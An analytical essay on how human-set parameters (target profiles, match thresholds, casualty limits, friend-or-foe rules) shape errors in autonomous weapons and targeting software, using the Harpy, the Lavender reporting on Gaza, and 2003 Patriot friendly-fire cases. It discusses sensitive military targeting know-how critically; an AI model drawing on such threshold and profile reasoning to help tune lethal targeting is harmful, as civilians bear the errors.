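# The Reliability of Human-Specified Parameters in Autonomous Weapons and Lethal Decision Systems

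## What people specify before an autonomous weapon acts

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. People decide beforehand what the gun will treat as a missile and when it may fire, and nobody points out individual missiles to it. A parameter is any value, rule, record or objective that people set before activation and that the system then acts on.

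The Harpy, an Israeli weapon for destroying air-defence radars, is a simple case. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study, reconstructs an attack from the manufacturer's account. The crew programs a search area and launches the drone, without needing to know where any radar is. The Harpy flies to the area and listens for radar emissions. When it detects a signal, its software compares the signal's signature with a stored library of known hostile air-defence systems. If there is a match, the drone dives on the emitter and explodes. If the radar goes silent before impact, the Harpy automatically aborts the attack. The manufacturer, IAI (2025), sells the Harpy as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and its American partner Palladyne AI advertises missions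 of up to nine hours.

Before the launch, people have fixed:

- the category of target (hostile air-defence radars) and the judgement that such radars are lawful things to attack
- the library of signatures that stands for that category inside the machine
- how closely a signal must match an entry before the drone attacks
- the area of the search, and its length within what the fuel allows
- the rule that aborts the dive when the emission stops.

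Once people have set the parameters, the weapon determines whether a signal is present, whether it matches those parameters, which radar to strike, and when. No person looks at that particular radar. An anti-radiation seeker responds to radio emissions, so it cannot detect a family living beside the antenna.

Sari places the Harpy at the conservative end of the range because it recognises its target by the hostile emission, the same feature that defines the target category. That is a fair point about the sensor, but it depends heavily on the signature library. A signature can identify a model of radar, but whoever added the entry assumed who owns it. If both sides operate the same model, a perfect match can still select a friendly radar.

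The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from another Israeli company, Rafael. According to Sari's account of Rafael's 2019 announcement, the bomb uses deep learning to learn the characteristics of a target type before the strike, then compares them with its camera images as it approaches. In standard use, the pilot chooses the target type and allocates a target to each bomb during the flight. Rafael leaves it to the customer's policy and rules of engagement whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may hit something else, and has described automatic choice of a second target as a possible upgrade. A policy change or an upgrade can therefore change how decisions are divided between the pilot and the bomb without requiring a new weapon.

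Sari then imagines a system of this kind with a wider task: searching an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. People would still choose the target classes, build the profiles, set the required certainty and write the criteria for ranking targets. The machine would find, classify and rank candidates, divide up the attack and track each chosen object until impact. It would also rely on a weaker kind of evidence than the Harpy does. The outline of a vehicle in a camera image is a proxy for the facts that make the vehicle a military objective, so the attack can be only as good as the match between the outline and those facts.

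### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in March 2026. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the think tank CSIS. The update was due in early September, but a draft of *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) dated 3 November still quotes the 2023 wording as the department's definition.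 The 2023 version was therefore probably still in force then, though a citation in a philosophy paper is weak evidence.

The definition is broad enough to include anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, as Lundgren and Wood point out. Sari would exclude mines, which only react to whatever touches them, and missiles that a crew fires at a radar it has already chosen. Governments have argued over the same boundary for more than a decade in a United Nations group of experts in Geneva. According to Sari, the group's June 2026 draft includes weapons for which people have programmed the set of possible targets, but excludes those for which the people behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The draft would therefore include a Harpy searching for a target, but probably not a SPICE-250 whose target the pilot has supplied. Lundgren and Wood report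 that the group's 2026 meetings produced an agreed definition, though only for lethal systems, and they consider it too broad as well.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person orders the attack. Project Maven, a US military programme, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images and passes the results to analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data before it alerts an analyst, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a given address. The person's role varies, and Sari acknowledges that some tools may reduce it to confirming what the software proposes. In the Geneva talks, some states worried that having a person approve every proposal without looking would keep a system outside the legal category of autonomous weapons but not change who gets hit. Autonomous weapons and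 decision-support systems both depend on parameters, and a false database entry can cause errors in either.

### The kinds of parameter

*Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, describes the central parameter. It distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply it to a "what". With a gun or an ordinary bomb, a person judges that the enemy is at a certain place at a certain time, and the weapon needs no description of the enemy. Weapons of the second kind collect sensor data, which a machine analyses, and they apply force if the result meets a set of conditions called the target profile. Existing profiles use weight (many landmines), heat and shape (some anti-armour munitions), sound (some torpedoes) and radar signature (some missile defences).

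In the paper's simplest example, an anti-personnel mine might have a spring that gives way under 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine one that gives way under 150 kilograms. The anti-personnel mine is designed for people, but its spring responds only to weight, so a goat or most children could also set it off. Article 36 draws the things that fit a weapon's target profile and the intended targets as two circles that overlap to varying degrees, and says the commander has to manage the mismatch. A narrow profile will miss intended targets whose sensor data do not quite fit. A crude one will catch other things, so its users need tighter control over where the weapon operates. If a weapon homes in on heat from any vehicle engine, a commander who sends it to a road with mixed traffic has to treat civilian cars as fitting the profile.

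Objects seldom match a profile exactly, because sensors are noisy and vehicles vary in appearance. The software therefore scores how well an object fits, and people set the threshold at which the output changes from "hold" to "fire". Related limits apply earlier, when the system detects objects. NATO's targeting doctrine, which Sari summarises, specifies in advance how accurately a detection system must locate an object, how large the object must be, and whether the system must distinguish moving objects from static ones.

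Limits on area and time reduce the number of things a weapon could attack by mistake, though they do not improve how well it matches objects to its target profile. A profile for attacking ships that would be reckless in a harbour may be tolerable for an hour in an empty stretch of sea. The limits are reliable only while the facts used to set them remain true, and a longer search gives civilians more time to move into the area.

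Friend-or-foe settings determine how the weapon treats its own side. Usually, a radio sends a coded challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back the right reply. People load the codes and choose how the weapon classifies an aircraft that gives no valid reply. Such an aircraft could be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Commanders can also set limits on civilian harm, such as a maximum number of expected civilian deaths per strike, a minimum distance from a hospital, or a ban on certain munitions in towns. A minimum distance is easy to encode if the map is right. A limit on expected deaths requires an estimate of who will be near the target, but when a weapon finds its own target, nobody knows at launch where the target will be.

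NATO staff build a folder of intelligence on each candidate target, review its quality and then place approved targets on lists: the Joint Target List, a Restricted Target List for lawful targets that carry special limits, and a No-Strike List. Sari stresses that staff approve the target as the folder describes it, and that days or weeks may pass before anyone attacks the real object. A decision-support system may base its recommendations on these records, and a weapon may carry an extract on board. In either case, the software cannot detect on its own that a headquarters has moved out.

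The last kind of parameter applies to systems that learn. An engineer training an image recogniser supplies labelled pictures and a training objective rather than a list of features. The objective is a formula that scores the recogniser's mistakes, and a program adjusts the recogniser's internal numbers until the score improves. If the engineer chooses a formula that gives the same penalty for overlooking a rocket launcher as for mistaking a lorry for one, training will treat those mistakes as equally bad, even if the commander does not.

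### From intent to match

Suppose a commander intends to destroy the enemy's mobile rocket launchers in a valley before dawn. The law of war already limits this intent. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects, though civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and to minimize civilian harm. Lawyers disagree on whether people can complete target verification before they activate the weapon.

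Someone then turns the intent into a written rule: attack any vehicle that carries a bank of tubes, inside this boundary, between two and five in the morning, if the match score is at least 0.9. Some meaning is lost in this step even when everyone is careful. The national manuals that Sari compares state the required certainty in words. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt where doubt is "substantial", and Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not. Only Norway's formula comes close to a number, but the machine needs one, so an engineer or an officer has to choose the 0.9.

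Programmers and analysts then express the rule in software, training pictures, a map and clock settings. In flight, the camera takes an image, and the software scores it and checks whether the score clears the threshold.

An encoding error is any mismatch between what people intended, or what is true, and what the system was given to act on. The rule about tubes is a specification error because a lorry carrying drainage pipes satisfies it, so the weapon would attack the lorry. If the rule is sound but an analyst drew the boundary from a map older than the refugee camp in the valley, the fault is a data error. If the rule and map are both right but the program swaps latitude and longitude, the software departs from its specification, which is an implementation error. These errors can cause the same harm but need different remedies: rethinking the rule, updating the record, or fixing the program.

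The division between data and specification is somewhat less clear in learned components, where labelled pictures largely take the place of written rules. A picture of a pipe lorry labelled "launcher" is an ordinary data error. But if the collection has no pictures of pipe lorries, every label in it can be correct, and the gap is better understood as an incomplete specification.

Some wrong attacks involve no encoding error. An enemy can build a decoy, jam a sensor or fake a signal, and smoke can spoil an image. The 2012 version of the US directive listed human error and software coding errors alongside jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of "unintended engagement". In the passage that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, it defined that term as damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend as targets. Read literally, this definition fits the pipe lorry better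 than a stale record. If a database lists a school as a barracks and the crew attacks it, the crew has hit the building it meant to hit. The definition of encoding error therefore has to include a mismatch with the facts as well as with what people wanted.

Engineers have two kinds of check against all this, with confusingly similar names. Verification shows that a system meets its specification: that the software fires at 0.9 and holds at 0.89, stays inside the boundary and stops at five o'clock. Validation shows that the specification is the right one for the intended use, which here means asking whether vehicles with tubes in that valley really are launchers. The pipe lorry would pass verification without a murmur. (NATO's term "target validation" is something else again, the staff's legal and operational approval of a single target.)

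Both checks assume that the specification does not change. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that can learn in real time and alter its own program almost certainly could not go through the testing that armed forces need before fielding it, and Article 36 would prohibit systems that can change the conditions under which they apply force. It is unclear whether the SPICE-250 raises this problem. Rafael announced that the bomb learns its target's characteristics "ahead of the strike", which would mean that the profile is fixed in flight and can be inspected beforehand. Sari is less sure, and notes that if the weapon adjusts its own profiles or thresholds, it is no longer only applying a legal judgement that people made.

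## How a threshold turns a match score into an attack

In the rocket-launcher example, someone decided that a match score of 0.9 was high enough to fire. A short calculation from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, shows what they were committing to.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful target, and suppose the weapon can only attack or hold. If it attacks, there is a probability of 1 − p that it hits something else, such as a civilian lorry. Call the cost of that wrongful attack C1. If it holds, there is a probability of p that it lets a real target go, at a cost of C2. Over many similar objects, attacking costs (1 − p) × C1 on average and holding costs p × C2. Attacking is therefore the better choice when

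(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2.

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the weapon should attack only if

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful attack is relative to a missed target. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Norway's more-likely-than-not standard would put the threshold at 0.5, which implies that the two mistakes are equally bad.

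The calculation can also be reversed to find how a chosen threshold weighs the two mistakes. If the score really is a probability, an officer who sets the threshold at 0.9 has treated a wrongful attack as nine times as bad as a missed launcher, even if he has never thought about it that way. An engineer who leaves the software at a default of 0.5 has treated them as equally bad. Testing can show how many mistakes of each kind a threshold will produce, but it can't settle the value judgement of how many missed launchers are worth one dead lorry driver.

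The formula is simplified. It assumes that a correct decision does no harm, though an attack on a real launcher may also kill people nearby. It treats C1 and C2 as fixed, though hitting a full bus is worse than hitting a lorry with one driver, and missing a launcher is worse if it is about to fire on a town. It also leaves out the option of waiting for a better look, which is often best when p is neither high nor low. Some people hold that no number of missed targets could offset one wrongful killing, which makes C1 in effect infinite and the threshold 1. A weapon with imperfect sensors would then never fire, so anyone who fields one has accepted a finite ratio of C1 to C2.

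### Base rates and calibration

The formula requires the probability that this particular object is a real target. Tests of a weapon usually measure how often it flags real targets and how often it flags other things. Calculating the probability from those two rates also requires the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the things the system examines.

Suppose a weapon flags 95% of the real launchers it examines and 1% of everything else. Here is what happens when it examines 20,000 objects in two different places:

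| | One real target in 200 objects | One real target in two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 10,000 |
| Real targets flagged | 95 | 9,500 |
| Other objects | 19,900 | 10,000 |
| Other objects flagged | 199 | 100 |
| Share of flagged objects that are real | 32% | 99% |

The sensor and the software are the same in both columns. In the first location, two out of three flagged objects are not launchers, because there are so many ordinary vehicles to mistake for them. A weapon that fired at everything it flagged would fall far short of a 0.9 standard there but easily meet it in the second location. To reach 0.9 in the first location while still detecting 95% of launchers, the weapon would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,900 instead of one in 100.

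A match score can replace p only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects scoring 0.9 are real targets. The raw output of an image recogniser often isn't calibrated. Engineers can correct it by running the software on labelled examples and recording how often objects with each score were real targets, but the corrected score depends on the base rate of real targets in those examples.

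Suppose half the vehicles in the test collection were launchers, and nine out of ten vehicles scoring 0.9 were launchers. In a valley with 199 other vehicles for each launcher, a vehicle with the same score has only about a 4% chance of being a launcher (odds of 9 to 199). Among vehicles with that score, the officer who thought he had set a nine-to-one standard would hit about 22 wrong vehicles for each launcher.

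If the new base rate is known, an engineer can recalculate the scores. In war it often isn't known, since the number of launchers in the valley may be what the commander is trying to find out. The base rate also falls as the weapon destroys launchers, so a threshold that was acceptable at first may be too low two hours later. The recalculation also assumes that launchers and other vehicles look much as they did in the test. If the valley has a pipe factory, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%, and changing the base rate won't correct for that.

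### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, gives a detailed public account of an army moving such a threshold, applied to people rather than vehicles. It describes a decision-support system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The account relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

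According to these officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned which characteristics to look for from the records of known operatives. The officers did not list those characteristics, but Abraham points to a 2021 book in which the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 described a similar machine. The characteristics given as examples in the book include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

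At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but this was not a count of Hamas fighters. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said the total changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar", and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. When too few people had a high enough rating, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

In the formula, lowering the threshold means that a wrongful killing now counts as less bad, or a missed militant as worse. B. instead described superiors shouting for more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of similar pressure from the prime minister, who asked about two days into the war why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff reportedly replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

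The officers said the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They judged 90% of the selections correct. Because the sample came from people the system had already marked, this figure estimates the share of marked people who were real targets and already accounts for the base rate. Applied to 37,000 people, a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. That is about one in 620 of Gaza's residents, so a system can wrongly mark a small fraction of a population and still be wrong about a tenth of its targets.

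With several hundred people in the sample, chance would shift the 90% accuracy figure by only a few percentage points. A bigger problem is that Abraham describes it in one place as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration, so flagging a police clerk could count as correct under the first description and as an error under the second.

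The sample also tested the threshold in use at the time, and the army later moved it. People just above a threshold are the weakest matches among those who clear it, so if the ratings are at all informative, the error rate among them is higher than average. Suppose that 20,000 people clear a high threshold and 5% of them are misidentified, and that lowering it adds 10,000 more, of whom 30% are misidentified. The overall error rate rises only to about 13%, which obscures the much higher rate among the people added.

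Some of the reported mistakes began before anyone set a threshold. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the team meant to include them, this was a specification error, because the category was too broad for the purpose. Including them would have made the system more likely to mark other people whose communications resembled theirs. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, a brother or a stranger. Those are data errors, because the record linked the phone to the wrong man.

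Human review could have caught some of these errors. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the voice was a man's, because the armed groups have no women. That check catches some errors, but it would not catch a civilian man whose brother gave him a phone. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", then alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, but on several occasions he was not there when the bomb hit. If Lavender and the tracking were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, a militant would be at home in only 81% of strikes.

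The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this account. In its statement to the Guardian, which covered the same material, the IDF described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF denied using artificial intelligence to identify operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said that analysts must independently verify that every target is lawful, and that commanders assess each strike individually.

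The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer describes a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and says the army used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he says, and adds that people make the final decisions. He does not name Lavender, but he describes the same army using a scored list with an adjustable cut-off. The lecture does not show how carefully officers checked targets after October 2023. The IDF statement and the six officers' accounts could both be accurate, since the statement describes what the army's directives require and the officers described what they did.

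More testimony came out in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about their film, Abraham and Szor (2026) say that soldiers calculated how many innocent people a strike would probably kill in each house, and that in many cases the target was not there. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that interviewees again described AI-based systems identifying suspected low-ranking Hamas members. The film adds useful support, but it is less independent than 24 interviews might suggest, because Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation, and he and Szor had already published some of the testimony in articles.

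The IDF rejected the film's allegations the day after the premiere and objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF issued a longer rebuttal on 1 October, in which it denied letting AI select targets. By then, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the army was also describing the witnesses as junior intelligence personnel, which is hard to reconcile with doubting that they had served. The existence of scores and a threshold seems well supported, but the 10% error rate and the 20-second checks still depend on anonymous testimony.

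### Limits on expected civilian deaths

The threshold concerns whether the target is genuine, but armies have also set limits on how many other people a strike may be expected to kill. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked, and that on several occasions it allowed more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. In its statement, the IDF denies making such assessments by category.

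The two parameters compound each other. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. If ten such strikes killed everyone inside, and Lavender was right about nine of the ten marked men, nine of the 110 dead would be operatives, or about one in twelve. Each strike would still have been within a limit of 15 civilians.

The United States used similar numbers for about 15 years. Defense Daily, an American trade publication, traces them to the first day of the Afghan war in October 2001, when a drone crew had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar weren't civilians. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the drone operations cell, says Central Command then held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, partly to get past the lawyers. Under a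 limit of six, he says, a commander with four people in view could go ahead without argument.

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the number was 30. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for that war, said in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* that a strike on Saddam Hussein that might kill up to 29 people was "not a problem", but at 30 planners had to go to President Bush or Defense Secretary Rumsfeld. The military later called such a number a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It varied with the target. In the later campaign against Islamic State, Gersten says, the value for a low-level commander was typically zero, while bin Laden's would have been 30. Abraham's sources reported 15 or 20 for a junior operative, which shows that two armies can set very different values under the same law of war.

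The American cut-off determined who had to approve a strike, but it seems rarely to have led to a refusal. Business Insider cites a book by Andrew Cockburn in which an Air Force general reports that commanders had asked at least fifty times for clearance to risk 30 or more civilian lives and had never been turned down. Gersten remembers much the same from 2015 and 2016. Whenever he woke the head of Central Command to ask for a value of 15, the commander told him to do what he thought best.

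These stories don't prove that the limit was useless, because they leave out strikes that planners dropped, or redesigned with a smaller bomb, to avoid having to ask. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily that lower values go with fewer civilian deaths, though a military may also set low values in places where strikes are less dangerous to begin with. Abraham's source B. gave more direct evidence that a limit can stop strikes if those who set it are willing to leave it low. When the Israeli limit fell to five, he said, it became very hard to attack, because a whole family at home would exceed it. The army then raised it again.

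The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018, and a spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that the zero limit in particular went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war against Islamic State, giving the group more time to commit atrocities. In the formula's terms, he thinks the planners had set C2 too low.

Among Israel's defenders, Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, regards the Israeli system as designed to minimise casualties. An army does need to estimate deaths in order to limit them. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, adds that the estimates were inputs to decisions, and that the film mistakes them for the decisions themselves. Grobman's distinction holds if commanders still asked whether killing a particular man was worth ten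 lives, because the limit was then only an upper bound on what they could approve. But if nobody examined individual cases, as Abraham's sources say, falling under the limit was enough for a strike to go ahead. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so being under a limit doesn't by itself make a strike lawful.

A limit on expected deaths per strike also does not cap the total. A thousand strikes that are each expected to kill 15 people all stay within a limit of 15, but together they can be expected to kill 15,000. Ben Daniel's main complaint about Gaza is that officers could defend each strike individually while the number of dead kept rising. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets there in the first 35 days of the war.

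Even for a single strike, the effect of a casualty limit depends on how planners calculate expected deaths. A house with a one-in-ten chance of holding 100 people has an expected toll of ten if everyone inside would die, the same as a house that certainly holds ten. Both pass a limit of 15, though a strike on the first could kill 100 people. The population data may also be poor. Garlasco told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon compare its predicted deaths with actual ones. Planners cannot calibrate their estimates without that comparison. The Pentagon called its estimation process rigorous but said that statistics on how well a particular tool reduces casualties were generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predictions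 and outcomes did differ.

On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers on the second floor. According to the Pentagon's report, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would otherwise have refused. Even a limit of zero civilian deaths allows a strike if the estimate for the building is zero.

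## Classification rules that misidentified friendly aircraft

Official inquiries examined the mistakes of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, so the evidence about it is firmer than the testimony about Lavender. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and a third friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. Its computer classifies the objects that the radar tracks into categories such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, and operators see each result as a symbol on a screen. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires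 unless an operator stops it. The same battery can therefore be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system, depending on the mode.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's account:

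1. Before the engines started, ground crew tested the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder and found it working. On the way back, the navigator checked its switches.
2. The pilot began the descent to the base. A Patriot crew that was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles had the aircraft on its radar.
3. The Patriot's computer matched the flight path to its profile for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions as the Harpy does.
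4. The battery sent a coded challenge to the aircraft and got no reply.
5. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.
6. They launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

The Tornado was making a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until just before the approach and then dives towards the runway. In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) attributes the aircraft's match with the anti-radiation missile profile to this rapid descent. The inquiry called the profile "very broad" because its programmers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It thought they should have used much tighter criteria based on the known threat from Iraq.

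This was a specification error, because the Tornado satisfied the rule. McCarthy suggests that the criteria were generic because the Army sends Patriots all over the world. He adds that the crew could have typed narrower criteria if their headquarters had told them to, so the remedy did not require new software.

### Broad and narrow profiles

A profile for missiles may set ranges of speed and descent angle, and a direction of travel. Widening any of these ranges lets in more objects and never excludes one that already matched.

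Suppose the enemy's only anti-radiation missile dives at 700 to 900 metres per second, while a type in service elsewhere arrives at 250. A single range covering both must run from 250 to 900, which includes many speeds at which neither missile flies. A jet descending at 260 would match this range, but not one set for the enemy's missile alone. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) explain that engineers accept this because if they define a missile too precisely, one that flies slightly slower or comes in at a different angle will get through.

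Some invented numbers show the trade-off for 10 enemy missiles and 10,000 friendly flights:

| | Narrow profile | Broad profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missiles that match | 95% | 99% |
| Share of friendly flights that match | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Missiles that match, on average | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Friendly flights that match | 5 | 50 |

The broader profile matches 0.4 more missiles on average, but it also matches 45 more friendly aircraft, or about 112 for each extra missile. If the battery fired at everything that matched, the broader profile would be worth using only if missing a missile were more than about 112 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft.

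The friend-or-foe challenge is meant to improve this trade-off greatly. If it clears 99% of the friendly aircraft that match the profile, the 45 extra friendly matches fall to 0.45, or about one for each extra missile. Engineers can then justify a fairly broad profile, but only as long as transponders work, because an aircraft whose transponder fails has only the profile to protect it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of the challenge, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. The base rate was also unfavourable, since friendly flights outnumbered Iraqi ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

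Missing a real missile can also be deadly. In 1991 a clock error in a Patriot's software let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, as Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing*. A profile limited to known Iraqi weapons would also have depended on good intelligence about what Iraq owned. McCarthy recommends criteria that are "neither too broad nor too narrow". That is hard to dispute, but an officer couldn't use it to decide how broad the criteria should be.

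### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days after a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Both the pilot and the earlier Patriot crew treated a warning from their equipment as proof of an enemy, even though most of the forces around them were friendly. Ding reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

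On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident in the identification. The centre ordered two missile launches, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

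Hawley describes the final events differently. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so that someone would check again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare, but in automatic mode the system fires as soon as a launcher is ready. The interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18 while searching for a ballistic missile.

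The two versions may be compatible, because an order to make the launchers ready was in effect an order to fire. Hawley's version also offers an explanation of how a jet could have looked like a much faster missile, a question Central Command left open. The Defense Science Board cautions that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

If interference was to blame, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding describes how Patriot radars operating close together could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles when they followed the same aircraft. Suppose each battery is wrong about one track in ten. Both will be wrong about the same track one time in a hundred if their errors are independent, but as often as one time in ten if the same interference causes the errors.

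Narrowing the anti-radiation profile would not have protected White, because the system had classified the track as a ballistic missile. A tighter ballistic-missile profile might not have helped either, since a false track can have the speed and path of a real missile.

### Criteria, communications, training and rules

McCarthy examined the Tornado case at each level of command, asking which safeguards should have protected the aircraft and why they failed. Like the British inquiry, he treated the broad criteria as one of several causes.

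The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which McCarthy thinks was too slow to check a target within a minute. The inquiry lists this as "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Commanders had accepted the arrangement so that the battery could protect troops at Camp Doha in Kuwait. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

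The poor connection may also explain why nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used. This was a data error, since the battery lacked codes that the rule needed. Both McCarthy and the inquiry count the missing codes as a cause, but they may not have made much difference that night. The inquiry's best explanation for why the Tornado didn't respond was a failed power supply. If that disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

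The missing equipment would not have solved the wider communications problem. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and airborne radar planes were far from routinely sharing and matching their tracks. Bode and Watts describe a similarly isolated air-defence crew in Iran, which shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people. By the Iranian account, the crew tried to get authorisation but could not reach their commanders, and had about ten seconds to decide.

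The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on Iraqi weapons or on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was coming at their radar, and waiting would have seemed likely to get them killed. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

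Patriots had no general air-defence role in the war, but the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. Once the symbol for such a missile appeared and the challenge went unanswered, the rules allowed the officer to launch, so the classification settled most of the decision. Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its officials attributed the misidentification to the British transponder. The British inquiry accepted that the transponder had failed but also faulted the American classification criteria, rules of engagement and training.

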